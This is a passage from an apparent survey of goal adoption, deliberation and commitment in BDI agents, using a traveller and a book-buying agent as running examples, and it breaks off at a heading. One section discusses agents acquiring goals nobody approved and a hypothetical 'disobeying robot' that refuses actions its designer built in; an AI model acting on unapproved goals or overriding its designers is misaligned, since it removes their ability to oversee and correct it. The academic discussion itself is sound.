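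The reply is stronger for recognition than for acceptance. Even an obedient agent has to know whom to obey. Without tests of authority, scope and motive, it will obey the swindler in the arrivals hall as readily as the customs officer. The designer can leave these tests out only if every instruction is certain to come from a trusted source. That is plausible for a machine on a factory floor, but much less so for a program that reads messages from strangers.

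Acceptance is harder to defend on these grounds. An agent could recognise norms reliably and settle conflicts between them without ever asking whether obedience serves its own goals. The argument from autonomy shows that an agent needs this step to be autonomous, but not that a designer should want an autonomous agent, and someone building a tool may reasonably prefer not to have one. The two sides are also closer than they look, because an agent with an acceptance step may still accept every norm it recognises. This happens if it has a built-in abstract goal of being law-abiding and believes that obeying any norm contributes to that goal.

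### Relational styles

In the accounts so far, an autonomous agent takes on a goal from outside only if doing so serves its own ends. People often respond to a proposal with much less calculation. Some go along with whatever the other person suggests, and some reject a suggestion because of who made it. De Giacomo and Lespérance build such habits into a logic of goals, drawing on the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which psychiatrists developed for family therapy.

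In their example, Fred and Barney are deciding what to do at home. Fred proposes watching a film or playing cards. Barney proposes watching a film or having tea in the garden. The only other option is to go out. The film is thus something both proposed, cards only Fred, tea only Barney, and going out neither. A relational style determines, for each of these four regions, whether its contents survive the conversation as something Fred is willing to do. Four yes-or-no choices give 2⁴ = 16 styles, of which these are some:

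| Fred's style | What survives | Fred's goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | What both proposed | A film |
| Maintainer of his own world | All that Fred proposed | A film or cards |
| Acceptor of the other's world | All that Barney proposed | A film or tea |
| Acceptor of both worlds | All that either proposed | A film, cards or tea |
| Acceptor of what is in neither world | What nobody proposed | Going out |
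| Void | Nothing | None |

Suppose Fred accepts Barney's world. Before the conversation, Fred has the goal of doing some activity and a lower-priority subgoal of watching a film or playing cards. He first drops the subgoal. He then looks for the most specific goal above it that is compatible with Barney's proposal, which is the goal of doing some activity. Finally, he adopts "a film or tea" as a new subgoal of that goal, at the same priority as the one he dropped, and leaves his other goals unchanged.

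In the terms used so far, the new goal is still closer to a desire than an intention, because De Giacomo and Lespérance allow an agent to have prioritised goals that conflict or that it knows to be impossible. Fred commits himself to "a film or tea" only if that goal is consistent with what he knows and with his more important commitments. If the television is broken and it is pouring with rain, he keeps the goal on his list but does not pursue it.

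The same procedure covers the odder styles. If Fred accepts only what is in neither world, he drops his goal and adopts the goal of doing none of the three things proposed. Since he still wants to do something, the only option left is going out. This outcome follows from the style, though two people who make three suggestions and then do a fourth thing may look irrational. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that the agent always ends up with the combination its style prescribes, and that in thirteen of the sixteen styles it drops the goal it started with, unless that goal was bound to come true anyway. The other three styles are the maintainer, the sharer, and one in which Fred keeps only what Barney did not propose.

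The sharer's result assumes that Fred and Barney are choosing a single activity. Fred's goal is that he *eventually* watches a film or plays cards, and Barney's is that they eventually watch a film or have tea. Without the assumption, they could satisfy both goals by playing cards and then having tea, without watching a film.

The scheme also covers commands. An agent that drops its own goal and adopts the one it was ordered to pursue is an acceptor, one that adapts its goal to the order is a sharer, and one that refuses is a maintainer. De Giacomo and Lespérance point out that earlier research on artificial agents had mostly considered these three styles, whereas experiments suggest that people use all sixteen, with maintaining and sharing the most common. But the model describes what happens given a style, and they leave for later work how an agent should select one. The model can represent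 Fred giving in or refusing, but judging which is reasonable requires going back to his reasons.

### How commanded goals differ from self-generated ones

| | Self-generated goal | Commanded or requested goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for holding it | It serves another goal or a motivation of the agent | Doing what the other party wants serves a goal or a motivation of the agent |
| Who can cancel it | The agent | The agent can stop, but only the other party can release it from any obligation |
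| What ends it | Success, impossibility, or loss of its purpose | The same, and also withdrawal of the command or request |
| Must the agent tell anyone when it drops it? | No, unless others rely on it | Usually the party that issued it, and in joint work every partner |

If the traveller is autonomous, she obeys a command from her head of department only because obeying serves something she wants, such as keeping her job. Unlike her reasons for goals she sets herself, this reason also depends on another person's wishes, so she can hold the goal while thinking the workshop is a waste of time.

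This matters when the head of department withdraws the instruction. If she was going only because of the instruction, she can stay at home. If she has become interested in the programme, she may decide to go anyway, but she then has a new goal with the same content. A program that stores only "be in New York" cannot represent this change, so it will either drop a goal that the agent still has reason to pursue or keep one that she no longer has reason to pursue. Cohen and Levesque's theory deals with this by making a commitment relative to a reason, so that the agent can drop the goal once she believes the reason no longer holds.

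De Giacomo and Lespérance's model has a similar gap. The goal that Fred adopts from Barney depends on Fred's goal of doing some activity, so Fred drops it if he gives up that activity. But if Barney stops wanting tea without saying so, Fred keeps the goal until they talk again, because it does not depend on Barney.

An agent may be able to drop a goal without being free to. The traveller can stop trying to attend at any moment, but if she promised to attend, stopping breaks the promise, and only the person she promised can release her from it. With a norm, there may be no one who can release her; a customs officer who overlooks her cheese, for example, still has no power to repeal the law.

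### The duty to tell one's partners

Suppose the traveller and a colleague have agreed to give a joint talk, and the traveller is the first to hear that the organisers have cancelled the workshop. If the talk had been hers alone, she would only need to cancel her flight. If she does only that now, her colleague will keep preparing slides.

Cohen and Levesque's theory of commitment, extended to teams, covers this case. When partners have a joint goal and one of them privately comes to believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that it no longer has a point, she may stop working towards it. But she then acquires the goal of making this mutually known, which requires that each partner knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. An email that the colleague has not answered is not enough, because the traveller cannot tell whether he has read it.

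Joint goals are harder to drop than individual ones because an agent that drops one must then tell its partners. The benefit is that each partner can take silence as a sign that the others are still working. By contrast, when an autonomous agent drops an adopted goal under the formal rule in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, only its own set of goals changes, so Bill could let go of his end of the table without telling Anne.

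The case for a duty to notify is weaker where nobody is relying on the agent. If the traveller gives up the customs rule and decides to smuggle her cheese, no partner's plans depend on hearing about it, and no one expects her to announce it. Commands and requests fall in between. The head of department may have asked her to go because he needs a report on the workshop, and the longer she waits to tell him she isn't going, the harder it becomes for him to send someone else.

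### Inferring that a partner has given up

Partners do not always say when they have stopped pursuing a goal, so it is useful to be able to infer this from their actions. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) presents a method for an observer who has delegated a goal to another agent and can see each action that agent takes. The observer has no access to the agent's internal state, so it can only check whether the actions are bringing the goal closer.

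After each action, the method estimates how many steps remain to the goal. An increase suggests a wasted step, but these estimates are often wrong, so the method also uses landmarks, which are states that every successful plan must pass through. For example, a box must be at the airport before it can be sent by air. The method uses the nearest landmarks to predict which actions would make sense next. It marks an action as wasted only if the estimated distance rose and the action was not among the predicted ones. If wasted actions exceed a set share of all actions so far, the observer concludes that the agent has abandoned the goal. The method also checks for signs that the goal has become unreachable, such as the loss of something that no action can restore, and in that case the share does not matter.

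Using both signs made the results much more accurate in the tests. In a domain where drivers deliver packages by truck, landmarks alone gave a precision of 18.8%, so fewer than one in five of the actions marked as wasted really were. One of the distance estimates alone reached 47.4%. The two together marked every wasted action and no others.

Pereira and colleagues describe the permitted share of wasted actions as a measure of the observer's patience, and two of their examples show how much the observer's judgment depends on it. In the first, a plane has to deliver two boxes but makes an unnecessary flight to another airport and back, which wastes two of its nine actions. The observer tolerates 30%, or up to 2.7 wasted actions, so it treats the plane as still committed. In the second, a truck has to take a box from the airport to another location and wastes two drives on a roundabout route.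 The observer tolerates no wasted actions, so it concludes that the truck has abandoned the delivery, even though the truck's last recorded drive took it to the place where it had to unload.

Tests of the method covered eight standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each, ten at each of three levels of tolerance. In some problems the agent ended up pursuing a different goal, and in others it took detours but kept to the original one.

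| Tolerance | Domains with no false alarms | Domains with no missed abandonments | Lowest detection rate in any domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 80% |
| 5% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 60% |
| 10% | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 60% |

(These are the tolerances given with the results. The description of the test problems gives them as 0%, 10% and 30%.) A patient observer never wrongly judged that an agent had given up, but it missed more of the agents that had. Results were weakest in two domains, one where satellites collect data and one where an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid. In both, the distance estimates had also been poor at picking out wasted steps. Each figure is based on only ten problems, so a single mistake changes a percentage considerably, and the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

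The conditions were also favourable, because the observer saw every action, knew the exact goal, and treated all actions as equally costly. Real partners have other things to do, and a colleague who spends the morning on his own work may seem to have abandoned the joint talk. The method can also make the opposite error. It counts wasted actions, so if a partner does nothing, the observer will go on believing that he is committed. A deadline would let the observer detect this, but the method does not include one.

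Still, an early suspicion is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the observer can begin with a reminder, which wastes little effort if the agent turns out to be on track. Pereira and colleagues also mention imposing a sanction and finding someone else to do the job.

### Goals that nobody approved

A delegated agent can also err by acquiring goals that nobody gave it. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) takes up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an agent that keeps learning from its surroundings may develop new objectives that conflict with the principles its designer meant to give it. Checking the agent before release is not enough, because the designer cannot foresee everything it will encounter. Costantini therefore wants agents to report new objectives to their users and to check themselves while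 running.

One of her mechanisms is a pair of rules that sit above the agent's ordinary program. Before pursuing an action or objective, the agent looks for a rule that states when it is permitted and a rule that states when it is forbidden. It goes ahead only if the permission rule, where there is one, is satisfied and the prohibition rule is not. Both rules can refer to the agent's current role and context, so a goal that is acceptable in a video game can be unacceptable on the street. A second mechanism checks conditions at a frequency the designer chooses and can attach a remedy to each condition that fails.

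With these tools a designer can impose a run-time rule under which the agent drops any goal that the designer did not specify and the user has not approved. As a condition with a remedy, it would read roughly as follows:

NEVER (goal(*G*) ∧ ¬specified(*G*) ∧ ¬approved(*G*)); if violated, drop(*G*)

In Conte and colleagues' account, an agent adopts a goal from outside only if it serves the agent's own goals, whereas here the agent needs someone else's approval for its own goals. The frequency of the checks also matters, since an agent that checks itself once an hour can pursue an unapproved goal for most of that hour.

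The hardest part is deciding what counts as specified. The booking program itself adopted the goal of finding a cheap flight, as a means of getting the traveller to New York. If "specified" covers only the goals that the designer wrote down, the program has to drop that goal or ask about it, and do the same for every other intermediate step. If it covers anything that serves a specified goal, the program is allowed to cancel a stranger's reservation to free a seat. A workable rule would have to approve some kinds of means in advance and leave the rest to the user.

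Costantini notes that the same checks in her scheme could also produce a "disobeying robot", which refuses to do something its designer built into it because ethical rules it has since learned forbid that action in the circumstances. Such an agent would need a further rule for deciding whether to follow its designer or what it has learned.

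## Choosing among candidate goals

Suppose the traveller has three candidate goals for Thursday: speaking at the New York workshop, accepting the invitation to Chicago, or staying at home for a birthday. In the usual BDI design, which *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reviews, one function generates options and another keeps those that are achievable given the agent's beliefs. Each of the three goals is achievable on its own, so she needs another way to choose between them.

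### The beliefs that support a goal

Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, explain how a desire becomes an intention by listing the beliefs involved. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) put the underlying principle strongly in an earlier presentation of the model, *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*: an agent cannot activate, keep, prefer or pursue a goal unless its beliefs support it. They divide the process into four stages, shown here with the goal of being in New York.

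| Stage | What the agent's beliefs must allow | The goal becomes | News that would undo the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something gives the agent a motive | Active (a desire) | The organisers cancel the workshop |
| Evaluation | The goal is not already satisfied, will not come about by itself, and is not impossible | Pursuable | A storm closes every route |
| Deliberation | The cost is acceptable, and the agent prefers the goal to any incompatible one | Chosen | The fare triples, or a better invitation arrives |
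| Checking | The agent knows a means, is able to use it, and has the right conditions for it | Executive (ready to act on) | The airline cancels her flight |

Paglieri and Castelfranchi use "goal" for all four results. In the terms used so far, an active goal is a desire, a pursuable goal is roughly a candidate goal, and a chosen goal is a goal proper.

Each kind of goal must meet the previous kind's conditions and some further ones, so when the agent loses a supporting belief, the goal returns only to the last stage whose conditions it still meets. If the fare triples, for example, going to New York becomes a pursuable goal again, and she may choose it again when the price falls. If the organisers cancel the workshop, she loses even the desire to go, unless something else draws her to the city.

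Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish three ways in which goals can be incompatible at the deliberation stage. Two goals may be impossible to achieve together, such as being in New York and being in Chicago at the same hour. They may compete for limited resources, as when one research budget may not cover both a conference trip and a new laptop. Or they may be two means to the same end, such as taking the noon flight and taking the noon train, so that achieving one makes the other superfluous. The agent chooses between incompatible goals based on its beliefs about how valuable each one is and how soon the chance to achieve it will expire.

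A goal passes most of these tests if the agent has no belief that rules it out. It passes the possibility test, for example, as long as the agent does not believe it impossible, which is a weaker condition than Rao and Georgeff's strong realism. The drawback is that a goal also passes the cost test when the agent has never thought about its cost, and so has no belief that it costs too much. The test of knowing a means, however, requires an actual belief. To intend to be in New York, the traveller must have chosen that goal, have chosen an action such as taking the noon flight, and believe that the action will get her there.

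The order of the stages is open to doubt. The agent weighs costs during deliberation, before it considers means during checking, but the traveller can hardly estimate the cost of going to New York until she knows how she would travel. Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether planning should come before deliberation, and they suspect that the four stages are a simplified reconstruction of processes that run in parallel. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, put planning earlier. Their agent forms a provisional goal from a desire and an opportunity, makes plans for it, and only then judges whether any of the plans deserves to become an intention. The agent judges costs better this way, but it spends time planning for goals it will never pursue.

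A larger gap is that the model lists the factors that affect a preference but gives no rule for combining them into one. If going to Chicago is more valuable but going to New York is a duty, the model doesn't determine which to choose. Other designs have the same gap. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* makes the same criticism of an earlier framework for moving goals between states, which relies on an unspecified deliberation function.

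### BOID

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and others introduced in 2001, fills the gap with a fixed order of priority. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. As Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, describe it, the agent has conditional rules of all four kinds and applies them as follows:

1. It starts with a set containing what it has observed.
2. It finds every rule "if *a*, then *b*" for which *a* is in the set and ¬*b* is not.
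3. If several rules qualify, it fires the one with the highest priority and adds *b* to the set.
4. It looks through the rules again, since *b* may have enabled some and blocked others, and stops when no rule has anything to add.

An agent's type depends on the order in which it prioritizes four kinds of rule: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A realistic agent puts beliefs before everything else. A stable agent puts intentions before desires, and *The role of goals in belief selection* gives the example of someone who would like a nap but can't take one because they intend to catch a plane. A selfish agent puts desires before obligations, and a social agent does the reverse. An agent can be more than one of these types. Of the 24 ways to order the four kinds of rule, six put beliefs first.

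Suppose the traveller has promised to speak in New York and has received the invitation to Chicago, and has these rules:

- **Belief:** if she is in New York on Thursday, she is not in Chicago, and the other way round.
- **Intention:** if she is in New York, she visits her friend in Brooklyn.
- **Obligation:** if she has promised to speak, she is in New York.
- **Desire:** if she has an invitation to Chicago, she is in Chicago.

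The two orders below differ only in whether obligations or desires come first.

| | Social: beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Selfish: beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Promise, invitation | Promise, invitation |
| Step 1 | The obligation adds New York | The desire adds Chicago |
| Step 2 | A belief adds "not in Chicago" | A belief adds "not in New York" |
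| Step 3 | The intention adds the visit to her friend | The obligation cannot fire, so nothing changes |
| Goals | New York and the visit | Chicago |

No belief or intention rule applies at the start, so the agent first applies a rule of the third-ranked kind. That rule selects one city, which blocks the other and determines whether the agent considers visiting Brooklyn.

Both agents are also stable. Suppose the traveller has already booked a ticket and has a second intention rule, "if she has a ticket, she is in New York". That rule fires before any desire or obligation, so the selfish agent also goes to New York, and someone who saw only the trip could not tell which type she was.

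Ranking the kinds does not settle a conflict within one kind. If she had promised to be in both cities, both obligations would have the same priority, and the rules would produce two possible sets of goals. BOID also lets the designer rank individual rules, but the designer has to supply that ranking. Wassel and Thomason compare the unresolved case to a person lying in bed, moved equally by ambition and laziness, who will have to decide but has no reason to favour either.

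### BOID*

Putting beliefs first does not fully protect an agent from wishful thinking. Pandžić and colleagues discuss Richmond Thomason's example of an agent that wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if the café has it. BOID represents these as a desire, "have decaf", and a belief, "if I have decaf, decaf is available". The agent applies the desire, then the belief, and concludes without evidence that decaf is available. The same kind of step was harmless when the traveller's goal of being in New York led to the conclusion that she would not be in Chicago, because not being in Chicago is a result of reaching her goal, whereas the availability of decaf is a condition for reaching the coffee drinker's.

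BOID*, the 2022 version, adds abductive rules, which run backwards from a purpose to what it requires, such as "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". From this rule, the agent forms the intention to have decaf if it is available, without concluding whether it is. If the agent is sure the café has none, it intends not to have any.

BOID* also separates generating goals from deliberating about them. Generation uses only beliefs and the intentions that earlier deliberation left in place. Deliberation starts from the agent's purposes, works back along chains of "in order to" rules, and revises the intentions. In another example, an agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch comes across a drowning child. One chain runs from keeping promises back to the lunch, and another from saving a life back to helping the child. The agent ranks saving a life higher, so it forms the intention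 to help and overrides the intention to have lunch.

Overriding an intention does not delete it. BOID* deletes an intention when the agent is sure that some condition for it cannot be met, but an overridden intention stays in the set with its priority reduced to zero. (The definitions need a small repair here. The one for generating goals fires the rule with the *lowest* number first, so an intention with priority zero would go to the front of the queue.)

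BOID* ranks purposes instead of actions. This is an improvement because the agent can now explain why it missed lunch, and because one ranking of purposes can cover many actions. But the agent still doesn't work out for itself that a life matters more than a promise. Pandžić and colleagues hope to replace the fixed priorities with rules that put obligations above desires only in some situations.

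### Three obligations and one book

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg test this kind of ordering on a case in which every source of goals favours a different choice. A software agent has to buy a book for its user as cheaply as possible. It bids $35 on eBay and asks a broker called El Cheapo to look for a copy under $30, promising to buy it if one is found. The user then says he needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. At that moment the agent wins the auction, and before it can withdraw its request to El Cheapo, the broker finds a copy for $28.

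The agent now has three obligations, but its user wants only one book and its budget is $50. The two cheapest copies would cost $63 together, so the agent can keep only one commitment. Cancelling the Amazon order carries a $10 fee, though Amazon might waive it for a regular customer.

| Seller the agent pays | Total cost, including any fee to Amazon | What favours this seller |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Penalties: only Amazon charges for a broken commitment |
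| eBay | $45 | Norms: public commitments come first, because losing a public reputation does the most social harm |
| El Cheapo | $38 | Desires: it is the cheapest, even with the fee |

Dignum and colleagues want a general method for merging these rankings into one, and they list five properties it should have. For example, it should respect any preference that no source opposes, and no single source should decide everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining different people's preferences can have all five properties in general, and Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman later showed that the same result holds for a single agent with several preference orderings.

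The agent could use a simple default rule and take the option that at least two of the three sources support. This would have worked if El Cheapo had found nothing. With the fee, Amazon is cheaper than eBay, so desires and penalties both support Amazon. Without the fee, eBay costs only $35, so desires and norms both support eBay. With all three sellers available, each source supports a different seller, so the rule gives no answer.

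Comparing the sellers two at a time may not help either. Dignum and colleagues don't say which sellers rank second and third for each source, but suppose that eBay beats El Cheapo on penalties and El Cheapo beats Amazon on norms. Then Amazon beats eBay on penalties and price, eBay beats El Cheapo on penalties and norms, and El Cheapo beats Amazon on price and norms. Whichever seller the agent picks, another seller ranks higher for two of the three sources.

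The remaining solution is to rank the sources in a fixed order. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if it puts obligations first, then norms, then desires, and such an agent pays Amazon. An agent that puts norms first is social, and it pays eBay. (In BOID, "social" means only that obligations come before desires.) An agent that puts desires first is hedonistic, and it orders from El Cheapo. A fixed order always gives an answer here, but that answer is the top option according to whichever source the designer put first. The other two sources matter only when the first doesn't rank one option above the rest.

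None of the three rankings accounts for the Monday deadline, which was the agent's only reason for ordering from Amazon. A ranking can reflect only the considerations someone has put into it, and these three omit the user's most recent request.

In the story, the agent does better than any of the fixed orders. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee and offers to pay eBay, then discovers that the seller misdescribed the goods, which allows it to cancel the bid. It buys from El Cheapo for $28 without breaking any commitment. The agent was lucky that the goods were misdescribed, but it chose to ask Amazon about the fee. A dutiful agent would have had no reason to ask, since it would already have paid Amazon.

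### Ranked chains of outcomes

When a rule in BOID cannot fire, nothing takes its place. A traveller who can't go to Chicago might still want to speak there by video, but she needs a separate rule for that. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, put the alternatives into the rule itself. In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon:

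saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". Alice would most like to visit John. If she can't, she will visit her parents, and if that is impossible too, she will stay at home with a film. One chain of this kind yields four attitudes:

- Her **desires** are all the outcomes in the chain, since she finds each of them acceptable.
- Her **goal** is the outcome she prefers, visiting John.
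- Her **intention** is the best outcome that does not conflict with her beliefs. If she knows that John is away, she intends to visit her parents.
- Her **social intention** is the best outcome that is both possible and permitted. If John is under house arrest and the law forbids visitors for the first two months, she could go to his house, but a law-abiding Alice visits her parents.

(A "goal" here can be something the agent believes impossible. Alice still has the goal of visiting John when she knows he is away, which most of the other authors would call a desire.)

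Chains can also conflict. Suppose John is ill, and Alice has a second rule to stay away from sick people or, failing that, to keep the visit short. If her wish to see him outranks this rule, she discards "stay away", moves to the next item in that chain, and makes a short visit. If the rule about illness outranks her wish, she stays away and visits her parents. If she cannot rank the two rules, she gets no goal from either chain. If she ranks staying away higher but cannot avoid seeing him, she commits herself to a short visit, although her preferences alone would have ruled out going.

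Governatori and colleagues prove that the computation needed to derive these attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of the agent's rule set, so the method stays practical for large rule sets. The drawback is that whoever writes the chains has to think of the second and third choices beforehand.

### Fixed orders and expected utility

The main alternative to all these orderings is to weigh the options by expected utility. The agent assigns a numerical value to each possible result, multiplies it by the probability of that result, and adds up the products for each option. With a fixed order, the agent needs none of these numbers and only has to know which rules apply and which source or outcome comes first.

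The book-buying case shows what the numbers add. Let *R* be what the damage to the agent's reputation on eBay is worth in dollars, *h* the hassle of letting El Cheapo down, and *f* the fee that the agent expects to pay Amazon, which is at most $10. Each option then has an expected cost:

- Amazon: 40 + *R* + *h*
- eBay: 35 + *f* + *h*
- El Cheapo: 28 + *f* + *R*

El Cheapo is always at least $2 cheaper than Amazon, because 28 + 10 + *R* is less than 40 + *R* + *h* whatever the values of *R* and *h*. So Amazon, the dutiful agent's choice, is never the cheapest. Between eBay and El Cheapo, *f* cancels out, and eBay is better only if *R* is more than 7 + *h*. The agent only has to judge roughly whether its reputation on eBay is worth more than about $7 plus some hassle, which for a regular user it probably is.

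The same sum can include the risk of missing Monday's deadline. If a late copy would cost the user $30, and El Cheapo's copy has a 20% chance of being late, that adds $6 to El Cheapo's expected cost. Amazon would then be cheaper than El Cheapo if the fee applied in full and the hassle was worth less than $4.

The chains can also lead to a poor choice when Alice is uncertain. She moves on to her parents only if she *believes* that John is away, so if she merely suspects it, she still goes to his house. In the example, her parents live close to John, so a wasted trip takes only a few minutes. Suppose instead that they live on the other side of town and she has time for only one journey. Seeing John is worth 10 to her, seeing her parents 8, and a film 4. If *p* is the probability that John is in, going to his house is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is more than 8 only if *p* is above two-thirds.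 If she thinks there is an even chance that he is out, she should visit her parents, but if she follows the chain, she goes to John's house.

Some methods that order goals also take limited account of the probability of success. In *Arguing for Decisions* (2013), the agent pursues its more important goals even at the expense of less important ones, except when success is unlikely. This rule would stop Alice from making a hopeless trip, but it gives her no way to compare a moderate chance of a better afternoon with the certainty of a slightly worse one.

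A strict order also ignores how strong each desire or obligation is. A dutiful agent would miss its sister's wedding to return a library book on time, because no desire, however strong, can outweigh an obligation. As a partial remedy, Wassel and Thomason suggest letting priorities vary with the situation. A robot whose rule is to recharge when its battery falls below 50% has no reason to recharge at 90%, even if it is idle beside the charger. They would give it a reason to recharge whenever the battery is less than full, and raise the priority of that reason as the charge falls. This works well for the robot, though the priority is now starting to function like a utility.

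They concede that orderings also have trouble with compromise. Their dieter wants a slice of cheesecake and wants just as much to keep to the diet. A low-calorie dessert might be a sensible solution, but the dieter has no desire for one, so no rule produces it and it isn't among the possible outcomes. Maximizing expected utility can lead to the compromise. If the dessert satisfies each desire 6 out of 10, it scores 12, against 10 for satisfying one desire completely and the other not at all. But the dessert must already be among the options, because calculating expected utility doesn't generate new ones.

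Weighing has its own weaknesses. The agent needs a probability for every uncertainty and a value for every result, on a scale that makes money, reputation and broken promises comparable. If the figures are guesses, the answer can be precise but wrong. Dignum and colleagues add that fixed weights suit only some situations, since an extra $10 matters less to someone with a high income, and an obligation matters more when the agent knows and likes the other party. This is a good objection to giving each source one permanent weight, but it is less damaging to expected utility in general, because a utility function can take income and friendship into account, and a fixed order of priority is no more flexible.

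A more serious worry is that an agent that weighs norms against other gains will break any norm when the gain exceeds the penalty. If it counts only the $10 fee, it will cancel any order as soon as cancelling saves it $11. This is probably fine for a cancellation fee, since the seller allows buyers to cancel if they pay it, but it is much less acceptable for a rule against opening other people's mail, where paying the fine is not meant to buy permission. Governatori and colleagues' social intentions handle such rules better, because the agent removes forbidden outcomes before it chooses among the rest, however much those outcomes would save. A designer could use that step for norms the agent should never break for gain, and weigh the remaining options by expected utility. In the book-buying case, an agent that treats its public commitments as binding pays eBay even if its reputation there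 is worth less than $7.

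## Conditions for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as one that an agent must keep until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal will never come true. The agent can also attach a reason to the goal, and may then drop the goal once it believes that the reason no longer holds.

### Persistent goals

Let *p* be "the traveller is in New York on Thursday". The goal needs a date, because otherwise a storm that closed the airports for three days would not make it impossible, and she could simply go next month. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a definition that looks like this in the notation used so far, with ∨ for "or":

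P-GOAL(*p*) = BEL(¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(◇*p*) ∧ [GOAL(◇*p*) U (BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*))]

Levesque and colleagues call an agent *fanatically* committed to a goal *p* if she believes that *p* is false now, wants it to be true at some point, and goes on wanting it until she believes that it is true or that it never will be. This "until" is weak, meaning that she keeps the goal forever if she never comes to believe either.

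The "until" clause only forbids her to stop early, while other parts of the theory make her stop. An agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so if she believes that she will never be in New York on Thursday, being there can no longer be her goal. Once she believes that she is there, BEL(¬*p*) is false and the goal is no longer persistent.

The relativised version adds a reason *q*:

P-GOAL(*p*, *q*) = BEL(¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(◇*p*) ∧ [GOAL(◇*p*) U (BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*) ∨ BEL(¬*q*))]

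If *q* is "the workshop is going ahead", the traveller may drop her goal of going to New York when she hears that the organisers have cancelled. The definition also allows her to go anyway, and she may decide to do so to see her friend in Brooklyn. The condition *r* in Dignum and Conte's rule is similar, but it depends on whether the workshop is in fact going ahead, whereas *q* releases her only when she *believes* that it isn't, so she is still committed if the organisers cancel while she is on the plane with her phone off.

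### From commitment to intention

Cohen and Levesque define intention as a persistent goal with a particular kind of content. To intend an action is to be committed to having done it knowingly. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, it is roughly

INTEND(*a*) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(*a*))?; *a*))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "and then". The agent is committed to a history in which it believed it was about to do *a* and then did *a*. Suppose the traveller intends to take the noon flight to New York, walks through the wrong gate, and boards that same flight believing it is going to Boston. She has taken the flight and will get to New York, but she has not done what she intended, because she didn't know she was doing it. Levesque and colleagues require slightly more, that the agent believe throughout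 the action that it is doing it.

An agent can also intend a state, such as being in New York, without having settled on an action. It is then committed to having done something that brings the state about. Two conditions again exclude lucky accidents: before acting, the agent must believe that some action of its own would work, and it must not have the goal that the action it takes will fail.

An intention is usually the last in a chain of relativised goals, each held relative to the one before. Suppose the traveller wants a hotel room in New York. Relative to that goal, she is committed to someone's booking a room. Relative to that commitment, she is committed to booking it herself, and relative to that, she intends to book it. If she finds that her colleague has already booked a room for her, she has what she originally wanted, and the commitments that depended on it have lost their reason.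 She can drop them all, even though she has not booked a room herself.

### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude and put the conditions for dropping it into separate axioms, so a designer can create a different type of agent by swapping one axiom for another. In their model, the future branches. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch and *optional* if it holds on at least one. In the table, *I* stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*), the intention that *p* come true on every branch.

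| Strategy | Axiom | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | *I* → inevitable (*I* U BEL(*p*)) | it believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*))) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*p*))) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

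Blind commitment restricts an agent's beliefs as well as its intentions. Under Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, an agent can intend something only if it believes that some possible future leads to it. A traveller blindly committed to reaching New York must therefore keep believing that she can get there, whatever the weather, until she believes she has arrived. Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention eventually ends, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. If a storm keeps the traveller from ever reaching New York, she can satisfy the axioms only by falsely believing that she is there.

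The open-minded axiom has the opposite weakness. It ties the intention to the goal, but Rao and Georgeff give no axiom for how long the agent must keep the goal, so an agent whose goals change every ten minutes can still satisfy the open-minded axiom.

### The New York example under each strategy

The table shows whether the traveller may give up New York after each of the four events from the start, assuming that she has learned of the event. (A real agent also has to decide how often to check for such events, and agent programs usually replace these conditions with simpler tests.)

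| Strategy | She arrives | A storm closes every route | The organisers cancel the workshop | A better invitation comes from Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal with no reason attached | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Persistent goal relative to "the workshop is going ahead" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single-minded | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open-minded | Yes | Yes | If New York is no longer a goal | If New York is no longer a goal |

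The fanatical agent and the single-minded agent behave too badly to be suitable for most purposes. Both fly to New York for a cancelled workshop, because the flight is still possible and nobody has told them what the flight was for. The relativised agent does better, but only because someone chose the right *q*. None of the rules determines what an agent should do about Chicago. Each rule either forbids her to consider it or lets her consider it without specifying for what reasons.

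### When the agent doesn't know

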